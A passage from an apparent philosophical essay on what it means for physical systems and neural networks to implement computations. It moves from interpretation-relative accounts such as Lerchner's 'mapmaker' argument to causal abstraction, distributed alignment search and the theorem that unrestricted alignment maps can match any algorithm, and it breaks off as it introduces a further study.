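Three-place accounts add an interpretation, I:

Implements(S, C, I)

Sprevak's gate implements AND under one interpretation and OR under another. These claims are consistent, just as a passenger can have different velocities in different reference frames. We can also treat implementation as a two-place relation, so that a system implements a computation if it does so under at least one permissible interpretation. If every interpretation is permissible, Putnam's rock implements every computation. If only interpretations that respect causal structure are permissible, the result is close to Chalmers's view, and the gate implements both AND and OR.

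Adding a third place, I, doesn't by itself make computation depend on people, because several kinds of thing could fill it. If I is a mapping, it is a mathematical function, like the one that pairs 5 volts with 1, and the gate would implement AND under that function even if nobody had ever thought of it. If I is a context, such as the circuit around the gate or the history that gave the gate its function, computation is relational, but it depends on people only if the context includes them. If I is something an agent does, such as using the gate or deciding what its voltages mean, there is no computation without an agent.

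Curtis-Trudel defines implementation relative to a "labelling scheme", which consists of a function that groups physical states and a function that labels each group. A system implements a computational model relative to a scheme if its grouped and labelled states follow the model's transitions. The two functions correspond to the two ambiguities above, since what Sprevak's gate computes depends on the labels and what Shagrir's computes depends on the grouping.

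He thinks computational descriptions aren't trivial, even if every system implements every model, because we can fix the scheme in advance, whereas Putnam needs a different scheme for each automaton. Under a fixed scheme, whether a circuit computes AND is an empirical question, and we could find that it doesn't. Likewise, if we know which pathfinding algorithm a robot implements under a fixed scheme, we can predict its route, and the prediction could turn out to be wrong. The prediction isn't undermined by the fact that, under some other scheme, the robot implements an algorithm that takes a different route.

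Curtis-Trudel also gives reasons for choosing particular schemes. Engineers design modern chips to have two stable voltages, so it makes sense to group states around those voltages. They have more freedom in labeling the voltages, and some early computers used the opposite convention. For brains, the right scheme is an open scientific question. He stays neutral on whether any scheme is privileged in a deeper sense, so his argument defends the usefulness of computational claims but doesn't show that a laptop has a computation of its own. Someone who says that a gate computes AND relative to a stated scheme is reporting a fact, but may still have to explain the choice of scheme.

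### Computing as something that agents do

Other three-place accounts put an agent's activity into the definition. In 2014, Horsman, Stepney, Wagner and Kendon proposed that computing is the use of a physical system to predict the outcome of an abstract process. Suppose someone wants to add 2 and 3 on a calculator. She encodes the numbers by pressing keys, the calculator evolves into a new state according to physical laws, and she decodes that state by reading the display. If the calculator works, then

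decode(evolve(encode(2, 3))) = 2 + 3.

Someone who uses a calculator to answer a question must be able to encode the question and decode the answer without already knowing the answer. She also needs good reason to trust the calculator, since otherwise she would be testing it rather than using it. She couldn't use Putnam's rock this way, because she would have to work out the automaton's run herself before she could map the rock's states onto it.

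Horsman and colleagues call whatever does the encoding and decoding a "computational entity" and allow for cases with no obvious human user. This complicates the claim that their account makes computation depend on people. Someone who types a question into a language model and reads the answer clearly encodes and decodes. But nobody encoded the two numbers as a point on a plane inside Qwen, or looked at the plane to find out which was larger. One could say that the model's later layers decode the point, but then decoding is an ordinary causal process inside the network that involves no interpreter.

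Wiggershaus keeps the agent and draws on the philosophy of art. A caricature can represent Winston Churchill as a bulldog. It refers to Churchill, it shows features of a bulldog, and it attributes some of them, such as stubbornness, to him. Scientific models can work in a similar way. The MONIAC, a hydraulic machine about two metres tall, represents a national economy as water flowing between tanks. Wiggershaus argues that a computer similarly implements a program *as* something physical, such as a flow of charge. He illustrates this with the IAS machine, an influential early computer that John von Neumann's team finished in Princeton in 1952. Its users had to do four things:

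- Denotation: they specified which program the machine was supposed to run, such as one that loads a number and adds another to it.
- Exemplification: they interpreted some of its physical features as computational states. The charge in its cathode ray tubes, for example, counted as stored data and instructions.
- Key: they adopted a code that related these states to symbols, with a flow of charge standing for 1 and its absence for 0.
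- Imputation: they ascribed the coded states to the program. If the states didn't match what the program specified, the machine had miscomputed.

Wiggershaus adds two restrictions to stop people from turning a rock into a computer just by interpreting it as one. They must keep the interpretation fixed once they choose it, and the physical states must depend on one another reliably, so that different settings would have led to different results. He concludes that computation is objective in the weak sense that people can agree on an interpretation and then reason without their personal preferences affecting the result. It is not objective in the stronger sense of being independent of minds.

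If everyone forgot what the IAS machine was for, there might no longer be a program it was supposed to run, so nothing it did would count as an error. But its tubes would go on affecting one another as before. If an algorithm is a standard that people set and a machine can fail to meet, it makes sense for this account to include those people, but they aren't needed if an algorithm is a pattern of dependence among the machine's states.

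Researchers who study trained networks usually want to know about the pattern in their computations. Programmers specify the arithmetic the hardware should carry out, and the hardware can get it wrong. But nobody specified that Qwen should compare numbers by placing them on a plane, and there was no such program for anyone to refer to until researchers described one.

Schweizer's computational stance makes him an anti-realist. He thinks there is no fact about whether a system really computes beyond the usefulness of taking that stance. Drawing on his work, Coelho Mollo lists conditions that separate useful computational descriptions from unhelpful ones. The description should add to what we know, the system should be versatile and reliable, and we should be able to change its computations by intervening on its states. A lamp may "compute" the identity function, but it computes nothing else,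 so describing it that way explains very little.

Coelho Mollo also distinguishes thin from thick perspectives. A thin perspective depends only on the interests of one or a few people, and almost anyone can take one toward almost anything. A thick perspective includes a scientific community's theories, methods and standards, which limit what its members can reasonably describe as computing. He thinks thick perspectives can both avoid the conclusion that everything computes and allow for computations that go wrong, but he still prefers the mechanistic account.

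Some of these conditions for usefulness, such as whether the system is reliable and how it responds to interventions, don't depend on us, although whether a description interests us does. An anti-realist and a realist could therefore agree about every experiment on a network and disagree only about whether a successful description is an account of what the network *is* doing or just the best way to think about it.

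### Lerchner's mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner's argument leaves less room for agreement. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, he argues that computation can't exist without a conscious agent, whom he calls a mapmaker. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, although he states that his findings don't reflect the company's views, and readers downloaded the paper more than 28,000 times in its first six weeks, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026). His main target is the idea that computation could produce consciousness, but he gets there through an argument about computation itself:

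1. For a system to implement a computation, there must be a mapping f from its physical states to abstract states. If the system goes from p to p′ while the computation goes from A to A′, then f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′.
2. The abstract states are concepts, which exist only in agents who have formed them from experience. A clustering algorithm may group images of red things together, but its group is only a region in a space of numbers and not the concept of red.
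3. Since f connects the machine's states to an agent's concepts, it isn't in the machine. The agent supplies it.
4. Physics can make a system settle into stable states, as when a transistor holds at 5 volts. But physics doesn't supply a finite alphabet of symbols. An agent has to decide that many slightly different voltages all count as "1".
5. A physical process therefore counts as a computation only because a mapmaker has divided it into symbols.

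Lerchner applies this to neural networks too. Their activations may look continuous, but computers store them as floating-point numbers, each a symbol from a finite set. He says switching to analog chips wouldn't help, because anyone who picks out a physical state as a "readout" or "hidden state" has already treated it as a symbol.

The second step is open to doubt. The abstract states in the standard definition of implementation don't have to be concepts like red. For example, the states A and B of Putnam's automaton are defined only by their place in a table of transitions. Perhaps only a conscious agent can *understand* that table, but it doesn't follow that only a conscious agent can make a system behave as the table specifies. People also need concepts to describe the orbit of Mars, but Mars orbited the sun before anyone had those concepts.

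Lerchner supports the fourth step by pointing out that a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event that makes no difference to the computation. He infers that the mapmaker's rules, not the physics, determine what happens in the computation. But in a working chip, such a small change usually makes no lasting difference to the next gate either. Dewhurst similarly says that the relevant physical properties are those that a mechanism's processing parts can detect. An engineer decides to call a range of voltages "1", but the transistors determine which voltages have the same effect.

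In reply to mechanistic accounts like Piccinini's, Lerchner imagines a device stepping through a series of stable voltages. One person could read the series as a melody, another as the same melody backwards, and a third as stock prices. Nothing in the voltages favours any of these readings. That seems right about a single series of voltages, but it is less persuasive about the device that produced them, because a music player and a program that calculates prices would respond differently to changes in their inputs. But even when we consider every possible input, someone could still swap the labels 0 and 1 throughout, as with Sprevak's gate.

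### Labels, partitions and grain

Ma and Kanai accept part of Lerchner's argument. They think it runs together three different things that people do when they identify a computation:

- They choose labels, such as whether 5 volts is called 1 or 0, or whether a series of voltages is a melody or a list of prices.
- They choose a partition. This includes where the system ends, which variables describe it, and which interventions to consider. A neuroscientist might describe neurons by their firing rates, for example, or by the voltages across their membranes.
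- They find the grain, meaning how finely to divide the system's states. Ma and Kanai argue that, once the partition is settled, the system's own dynamics fix the grain.

They deny that partitions and grain are arbitrary in the way that labels are, mainly because a partition can lead to false predictions about what happens when someone intervenes. By contrast, calling 5 volts "0" doesn't change what anyone should expect the gate to do.

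We can check this with Shagrir's gate. There are three ways to sort its low, middle and high voltages into two groups. We have seen that grouping middle with high gives OR and that grouping low with middle gives AND. The third way is to group low with high. Two low inputs then give a low output, which belongs to that group, but one low and one high input give a middle output, which doesn't. The inputs' groups therefore don't determine the output's group, so this grouping doesn't describe a two-state gate. It fails because of how the gate works, regardless of what anyone wants the gate to compute.

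Lerchner could reply that choosing which interventions to consider is just another way of choosing an alphabet. Ma and Kanai answer that this ignores the difference between a choice that can turn out to be wrong and one that can't. They seem to be right about the difference, but it doesn't single out one computation. Shagrir's gate has one bad partition into two groups and two good ones, and the two good ones lead to different computations. Ma and Kanai also say that a partition is inadequate if it systematically hides stable relations that a rival captures. By that standard, the three-level description is better than any two-group partition, since each of those merges voltages that the gate can distinguish. This is close to Dewhurst's answer and has a similar problem, because if the most detailed description is always the right one, the gate never really computes AND or OR.

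The follow-up paper by Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, gives a precise example of how dynamics could fix the grain. Let bₓ(w) be the output that a system gives if it starts in state x and receives the sequence of inputs w. Two states x and y count as the same if

bₓ(w) = b_y(w) for every possible w.

In other words, the system's future outputs would never reveal which of the two states it had been in. This rule doesn't mention anyone's labels, and it gives a definite answer once we specify the inputs and outputs.

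The same rule can give different answers about what a system computes if we specify the system's outputs differently. Applied to Shagrir's gate, the rule treats two input voltages as the same if replacing one with the other never changes the output. If we record all three output levels, all three input levels count as different. If we record only whether the output is high, then the low and middle inputs become interchangeable, and the gate computes AND. If we record only whether the output is low, then the middle and high inputs become interchangeable, and the gate computes OR.

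So the choice of partition can depend on an observer, but it doesn't have to. In the alarm, the next component responds only to high voltages, so the surrounding circuit has already determined which outputs matter. Researchers studying the gate on its own have to choose what to record, but as with a frame of reference, their choice doesn't decide what they will find.

Ma and Kanai acknowledge that their claim about grain depends on the partition, and they don't offer a rule by which a system would select its own partition. Competing rules for choosing the grain can also lead to different grains. One rule selects the grain at which a system's present state is most informative about its next state, while another, from integrated information theory, selects the grain at which the system's parts are most strongly integrated. Ma and Kanai think that the choice between such rules depends on one's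 theory of consciousness, and that experiments on consciousness can help settle it. Someone who only wants to know what a circuit or network computes can't rely on those experiments.

Kanai and Ma also distinguish between implementing a computation and intrinsically realising it. A system implements a computation if some mapping preserves the transitions for all the relevant inputs and disturbances. It intrinsically realises the computation only if the mapping also uses the system's own states, meaning that each group of physical states makes a real difference to what the system does. This requirement should exclude Putnam's groupings, but it doesn't settle whether Sprevak's gate computes AND or OR, because both labellings use the same two voltages, and the difference between them affects what the gate does. Only the structure that the two readings share seems to be intrinsic.

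Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, side with Lerchner. They accept that mechanistic accounts improve on the idea of computation as pure formalism, but argue that such accounts still depend on choices about a system's states, its boundaries and the mapping, and that physical facts alone don't settle these choices. That objection works against the claim that each system has exactly one computation, which we could read off from its physics. It is weaker against the claim that a system has a certain causal structure relative to a given partition, since physical facts do settle that.

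The experiment on Qwen involved choices of both kinds. Hindupur and colleagues chose to label one direction in activation space as the size of a number, and another name would have changed nothing in the network. They also chose which activations to treat as a unit and move from one run to another. That choice led to a prediction about the model's answer, which could have failed but held. Someone else might still divide the same activations differently, describe a different algorithm, and also make predictions that hold.

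## When does a neural network count as running a particular algorithm?

If two people divide a network's activations differently, they need a standard for deciding whether either has found an algorithm that the network runs. Getting correct answers and decoding a piece of information from the activations aren't enough. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare such decoding to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but it wouldn't follow that the pond represents the word. To find out which information a network uses, researchers have to change something inside it and see what happens to the output.

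The theory of causal abstraction sets out what such changes have to show. Like Chalmers's account, it holds that a system implements a computation by mirroring the computation's causal structure, but it doesn't require a separate physical region for each part of the computation.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a list of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from the values of other variables. We can write a neural network as a causal model with one variable for each activation, and an algorithm as a much smaller one.

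The standard example is an algorithm for a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the question is whether the two pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does, and "no" if only one does. Psychologists use the task to test for abstract thought. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, but pigeons have not shown that they can. One obvious algorithm uses three "same or different" gates, each of which outputs 1 if its two inputs are the same and 0 if they differ:

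B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0

Output = 1 ("yes") if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0 ("no")

An intervention changes part of a model and lets the rest run as usual. The simplest kind fixes a variable at some value, regardless of what its rule would have given. For example, if both pairs match, the circuit's answer is "yes", but if we fix B₁ at 0, the answer becomes "no".

A constructive abstraction is a simple model that we can get from a detailed one in three steps, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe. We ignore some of the detailed model's variables, merge the rest into groups, and then merge the values of each group, so that many different activations might all count as 1. The result has to behave as the detailed model does under interventions. Call the detailed model L and the simple one H. Let τ be the function that translates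 states of L into states of H, and ω the function that translates interventions on L into interventions on H. Then for every allowed intervention i,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm with it. Both must give the same state, meaning that translating and intervening commute. Choosing an input counts as an intervention, so the condition covers ordinary runs too.

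### A network small enough to check

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small network that meets this condition. It contains the two units from the first section, which test whether x₁ and x₂ are the same, and a second pair of units that does this for x₃ and x₄:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The next layer combines them:

k₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)

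k₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂), k₄ = max(0, h₃ + h₄)

The output is y = max(0, k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄). The answer is "yes" if y is 0 and "no" if y is above 0.

To compare this network with the circuit, we match h₁ and h₂ to B₁, which is 1 when they are equal, and match h₃ and h₄ to B₂ in the same way. We ignore the k units. The network gives the right answer for all sixteen combinations of 0 and 1 as inputs.

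An interchange intervention can test whether h₁ and h₂ play the role of B₁. We run the network on one input, called the base, but replace some activations with their values from another input, called the source. Here the base is (1, 1, 0, 1), the source is (1, 0, 0, 0), and we replace only h₁ and h₂.

| Run | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | k₁, k₂, k₃, k₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
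| Source | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Base with h₁ and h₂ from source | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes |

In the circuit, the base gives B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0, and the source gives B₁ = 0. Replacing the base's B₁ with the source's makes both variables 0, so the answer should change to "yes", and the network's answer does. Neither input produces "yes" on its own, so the swap can't have just copied a stored answer from one run to the other.

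The condition would fail if we allowed every possible intervention. Suppose the inputs are all 0 and we set h₁ and h₂ both to 1. Our mapping counts the first pair as the same because h₁ and h₂ are equal. But the network adds them, and a total of 2 has the same effect as a pair that differs. The network therefore outputs 0.02, or "no", while the circuit outputs "yes". No input produces this state, and under the theory, we can leave the mapping undefined for such states. Interchange interventions avoid the problem because they only insert values that the network reaches on some input.

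Whether a network implements an algorithm also depends on the range of inputs. This network implements the circuit for inputs of 0 and 1, but not for all numbers. If the first pair differs by 200 and the second by 1, y is 0.01 and the network outputs "no", although both pairs differ.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a larger network for the same task, with three shapes as the possible objects, and checked by computer that it matches the circuit. They checked all 81 inputs, all 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and all 531,441 combinations of a base with two. Such a complete check is impossible for a language model, so researchers usually try a sample of interventions and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

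Suppose a network scores below 100% because it treats one particular pair of different objects as the same, but otherwise matches the circuit. We would naturally say that it runs the circuit's algorithm and sometimes gets a comparison wrong. But an algorithm with that exception built in would match the network perfectly. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, strictly speaking, the network implements the algorithm with the exception. They suggest that the original may still explain more, perhaps because it is simpler, or because the surrounding system treats the odd answer as a mistake and tends to correct it.

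### Why trained networks need a change of coordinates

In the hand-built network, we could point to the two units that carry out each comparison. We can rarely do this in a trained network, because its variables usually share units.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to say whether both are 1. Its two hidden units hold a version of the inputs that has been turned through 20 degrees:

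h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. This gives the right answer every time, since the sum is about 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise.

Suppose we guess that h₁ stores the first input and h₂ the second. We run the network on (0, 1) and replace h₁ with its value from (1, 1), which is 0.60. If the guess were right, the network would now behave as if both inputs were 1. But h₂ is still 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the answer is "no". If we instead rotate (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees, we recover x₁ and x₂ exactly. Replacing x₁ with its value from (1, 1) and rotating forward again gives a sum of 1.88 and the answer "yes", so the first test failed only because we had chosen the wrong coordinates.

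Neither input has its own hidden unit here, but the rotated coordinates are still independent in a weaker sense, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define by two rules. If we intervene on two different variables, the order makes no difference, and if we intervene twice on the same variable, only the later intervention counts. Variables can satisfy both rules even when they share all their neurons.

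### Distributed alignment search

Nobody knows in advance which rotation will reveal a trained network's variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced a method called distributed alignment search, which learns the rotation from examples. Researchers first choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of rotated coordinates to match to each of the algorithm's variables. The search then repeats these steps:

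1. Take a base input and a source input, and work out what the algorithm would answer if one of its variables had the value from the source.
2. Run the network on both inputs and rotate the activations of the chosen layer.
3. Copy the coordinates matched to that variable from the source into the base, rotate back, and let the network finish its run.
4. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's, and adjust the rotation slightly to bring them closer.

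Only the rotation changes, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay the same. If R is the rotation, h the base's activations and s the source's, the new activations are

R⁻¹(the coordinates of Rh that we keep + the coordinates of Rs that we copy).

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried this on a three-layer network trained to solve hierarchical equality perfectly, including on objects it had never seen. In the first layer, they found a rotation under which the network matched the circuit with both comparisons in 100% of interchange interventions. The best result from a search through groups of whole neurons was 60%, and the neuron grouping closest to the learned rotation reached 73%. They measured these scores on the data they had used to learn the rotation, and reported the best of three attempts. Scores on new examples would be better evidence. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables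 in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes scoring the method on interventions held out from the search.

The method fails for some algorithms that solve the task. One alternative stores the identity of the first object and does all the comparing at the end. It gives the same answers as the circuit, but its best score in any layer was 55%, hardly better than guessing. Another alternative, with a variable for the first comparison only, scored up to 99%. This alternative is what remains of the circuit if we ignore B₂, so it isn't really a rival to the circuit.

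Geiger, Wu and colleagues also ran the search on untrained networks with random weights. It couldn't raise the score above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. They take the failure in small networks as evidence that the method can't create entirely new behaviour out of random structure. But since the search can succeed on an untrained network with a very large hidden layer, a high score from a network of that kind is weaker evidence that it runs the algorithm.

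Even a perfect score can be misleading about what a network has computed. In a second experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues studied BERT, an older language model, on pairs of sentences that differed in one word. The model had to judge whether the first sentence implied the second. They found coordinates that, in every test, behaved like a variable for whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". But a second rotation split these coordinates almost perfectly into one part for the first word and another for the second. At that point, the model seemed to have stored the two words without computing the relation between them, though a reader could work it out from the coordinates. The same check on the hierarchical equality network found no separate record of the first object, so that network does seem to have computed whether the objects match.

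In the original method, researchers had to find the right number of coordinates for each variable by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that also learns this number, and applied it to the language model Alpaca.

### Are rotations enough?

With a rotation, researchers can only find variables that lie along directions, in planes, or in the higher-dimensional equivalents of planes. Researchers who use rotations therefore assume some form of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The account of how Qwen compares numbers depends on this hypothesis.

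*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak form, that some are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a demanding version of the strong form "almost certainly false" for language models of the usual design, but finds abundant evidence that directions approximate some features well. The weak form is hard to refute, because even if one feature is not a direction, others might be.

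Whether a feature looks linear also depends on how researchers define it. Lee and colleagues describe tests on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Simple linear decoders distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the decoders instead distinguished the pieces of the player about to move from those of the opponent.

A rotation can still isolate some of the apparent exceptions. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which lies in a plane that a rotation can isolate. Small recurrent networks (which process a sequence one item at a time) trained to repeat a list of symbols are a better counterexample. They store a symbol's identity as a direction and its position in the list as a magnitude. If the same symbol appears twice, both copies lie along the same line, so no rotation can separate them.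 In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable in a large pretrained language model that needed such a non-linear description.

A rotation also produces only as many coordinates as a layer has neurons, so it can't give every feature its own coordinate when there are more features than neurons. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that a layer can hold exponentially more features than it has neurons, even if every feature is stored as a direction and later layers can read it linearly.

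### Implementation relative to a class of translations

A rotation is one example of what Geiger, Harding and Icard call a translation, a one-to-one re-description of a model's states that loses no information. They build their definition of implementation on translations. Let C be a class of allowed translations (no longer the computation, as in the previous section). Then a system L implements an algorithm H relative to C if

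some translation τ in C turns L into a model τ(L), and H is a constructive abstraction of τ(L).

They first propose this as a necessary condition, under the slogan "No Computation without Abstraction", and later say they are inclined to accept it as an analysis of implementation.

This makes implementation a three-place relation, but the third term is C, a set of mathematical functions, and not an interpreter. C also differs from the labelling schemes in Curtis-Trudel's account, because each of those is a single mapping, while C is the set of allowed mappings.

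Someone still has to choose C, and the reasons for the choice affect how far implementation depends on observers. One reason for allowing only linear translations comes from the network itself: each layer starts by taking weighted sums of activations, so it can easily extract information encoded as directions. But Geiger, Harding and Icard also expect the right restrictions to differ between brains and artificial networks and from one set of tasks to another, and they tie the choice to what we want to explain. On that view, our interests help determine which algorithms we credit a network with, but not whether a given translation works.

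The definition doesn't settle the dispute over labels either, since the small network passes all the same tests if we swap the labels on B₁ and B₂.

### The same function with different parts

Geiger, Harding and Icard test their definition on a second circuit, M*, which gives the same answers as the three-gate circuit, M. It has two internal variables:

D₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

D₂ = 1 if the two pairs show the same relation, otherwise 0

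The output copies D₂, so D₂ computes the whole answer from the four inputs in one step, and D₁ has no effect on the output. No part of M* serves to compare A₃ with A₄.

Yet a translation turns M* into M. It sets B₁ to D₁, and sets B₂ to 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and to 0 when they differ. This recovers the second comparison. For example, if the first pair matches and the overall answer is "yes", the second pair must match too. The translation is one-to-one, so it loses no information, and M* implements M relative to any class of translations that includes this one.

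The interventions help explain why it is hard to accept that M* runs the algorithm in M. Suppose all four inputs are 1, so that both circuits answer "yes". In M, setting B₁ to 0 changes the answer to "no". In M*, setting D₁ to 0 doesn't change the answer. To get the same effect as in M, we also have to replace the rule for D₂ with "1 if A₃ and A₄ differ, otherwise 0", which adds the comparison of the second pair that M* was supposed to contain already.

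We can't reject M* simply because the intervention rewrites a rule. Swapping a rotated coordinate in a trained network also changes the rules for many neurons at once, since each neuron's new value depends partly on the base and partly on the source. The translations differ more clearly, because each rotated coordinate is a weighted sum of activations, but no weighted sum of D₁ and D₂ gives 1 when they are equal and 0 when they differ. A class C that allowed only rotations would exclude this translation.

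Geiger, Harding and Icard attribute our reluctance to count M* as an implementation to our sense of what makes a good explanation. If a child solved the task the way M* does, we might not want to explain her success by saying that she noticed whether the second two objects matched. They are still willing to count M* as an implementation when C has no limits, despite a theorem about what unlimited translations allow. The translation also works in reverse, so on the same terms M implements M*.

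## Can any network be read as running any algorithm?

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that any neural network meeting a few conditions can be matched to any algorithm for the same task if there is no limit on the translation used, which they call an alignment map. If such a match is enough to count as running an algorithm, then Putnam was right, at least about these networks, that a system only needs the right inputs and outputs.

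### The five assumptions

The theorem assumes that:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could list them one after another, even if the list never ended. This holds for texts, which are finite strings of symbols from a finite vocabulary, and for digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input. Sutter and colleagues prove that this holds with probability 1 for transformers (the usual design for language models) with random initial weights, if we treat weights and activations as exact real numbers.
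3. In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it without a tie. This can fail for language models with large vocabularies, but seems to hold in practice.
4. The network is big enough. It must have room for each of the algorithm's variables, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task, so its answers on ordinary runs already match the algorithm's.

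Because of the fifth assumption, "any algorithm" means any algorithm that gives the same answers as the network. The theorem matches a network that does addition with every addition algorithm that would fit inside it, but not with a multiplication algorithm. The theorem covers only interchange interventions, including those that reuse values from earlier swaps.

### Why a map always exists

To see how the proof works, suppose a network takes a pair of bits as input and must compute whether both are 1. We number the four possible inputs, so that (0, 0) is 1, (0, 1) is 2, (1, 0) is 3 and (1, 1) is 4. By the second assumption, each input produces a different pair of activations in a layer with two units. Our map turns the activations for input 1 into the code (1, 1), those for input 2 into (2, 2), and so on, so either number in a code identifies the input.

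Next, we take an algorithm that stores the first input in a variable V and then checks whether V and the second input are both 1. We match V to the first half of the code. This works on ordinary runs because the network's input determines what V should be.

To test the match, we run the network on the base (0, 1), whose code is (2, 2), and replace the first half of the code with its value from the source (1, 1). The result is (4, 2), a code that no input produces. The algorithm would have V = 1 from the source and a second input of 1 from the base, so it would answer "yes". We therefore pair the code (4, 2) with activations that make the rest of the network answer "yes". The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and since a small enough change to them leaves the answer the same, there are infinitely many. We do the same for the other eleven mixed codes, using different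 activations each time to keep the map one-to-one.

The network now passes every test for this algorithm, and it can also pass every test for one that stores the second input instead of the first. Under that algorithm, the output for (4, 2) must be "no", because the base's first input is 0, so we would pair the code with activations that give "no". We don't have to change the network or know how it reaches its answers.

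The full proof repeats this layer by layer and requires that there be only countably many inputs. Since the real numbers are uncountable, there are then enough of them to give every input its own code in every coordinate, with enough unused activations left for the mixed codes.

Each half of the code works like the notebook in Chalmers's argument, but it can't outgrow the universe as his notebooks did, because a real number has endless digits and can hold any amount of information. Actual activations have limited precision, though. A single 16-bit activation has at most 65,536 possible values, so it can't identify every possible text. The theorem applies to idealised networks and doesn't show whether anyone could find such maps for real ones.

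### What trained maps can do

Sutter and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for three kinds of map. An identity map leaves the activations unchanged, so the search can only choose among whole neurons. A linear map rotates the activations. The non-linear maps were reversible residual networks, neural networks in which every step has an exact inverse, so they can bend the activation space without merging any two points. The researchers scored the maps on interventions that were not used in the search.

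They first repeated the hierarchical equality experiment on a network with three layers of 16 units, which solved the task almost perfectly. With linear maps, the algorithm that makes both comparisons matched the early layers much better than the third. This result alone would suggest that the network makes the comparisons early and has combined them by the third layer. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. On an untrained network with random weights, the most complex maps still scored over 80% in the first layer. As training went on, simpler maps caught up.

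The second experiment used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to choose between the two names.

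Only the two largest of the four models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned this task. Yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to all four models before training, and somewhat less well to the two smaller ones after training. The largest model began to solve the task around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training, and linear maps came close only once training had finished.

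These results for untrained models go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. But they don't show that an untrained model implements the algorithm. Causal abstraction also requires the model to match the algorithm on ordinary runs, where nothing is swapped, and an untrained model doesn't. No map can fix this, because applying a one-to-one map and then reversing it, with no swap in between, returns the original activations. The untrained model's perfect score on swaps means that the map has learned to carry out the algorithm. Checking ordinary runs would reveal this, but it wouldn't help us choose between two algorithms for a network that does solve the task.

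### The algorithm that no map could match

One algorithm's score stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, even though the theorem should cover it. This algorithm stores the first object's identity, and it had also failed with rotations in the original hierarchical equality experiment.

To find out why, Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on different numbers of examples. With their usual 1,280,000, it couldn't score above 55% even on the examples it had trained on. With only 1,000, it scored over 99% on its training examples. So the map could memorise a small set of examples but lacked the capacity for the full set.

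The network still contained the information about the first object. Among 1,280,000 random inputs, the researchers never found two with the same activations, and this held across ten random seeds. But the differences had become tiny. At the input, the closest two inputs with different comparison results were about twice as far apart as the closest two with the same results on both comparisons (0.16 against 0.085). In the third layer, they were about 45 times as far apart (0.015 against 0.00033). The network had moved inputs closer together when the task didn't require it to distinguish them, so a map that recovers the first object has to magnify very small differences.

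This helps to reconcile the experiments with the remark by Geiger and colleagues that the maps were strikingly difficult to find and that even reversible networks with many layers couldn't learn them. They are right about the first-object algorithm. But the same kind of map worked almost perfectly for the other two algorithms for the task, and for the one for Juana and Kristi. How hard a map is to learn therefore depends partly on what information is easily accessible in the network, as well as on the kind of map and the amount of data.

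### Several algorithms without elaborate maps

A network can match more than one algorithm even if we use only whole neurons. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to act as an XOR gate. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for explanations of how it did so.

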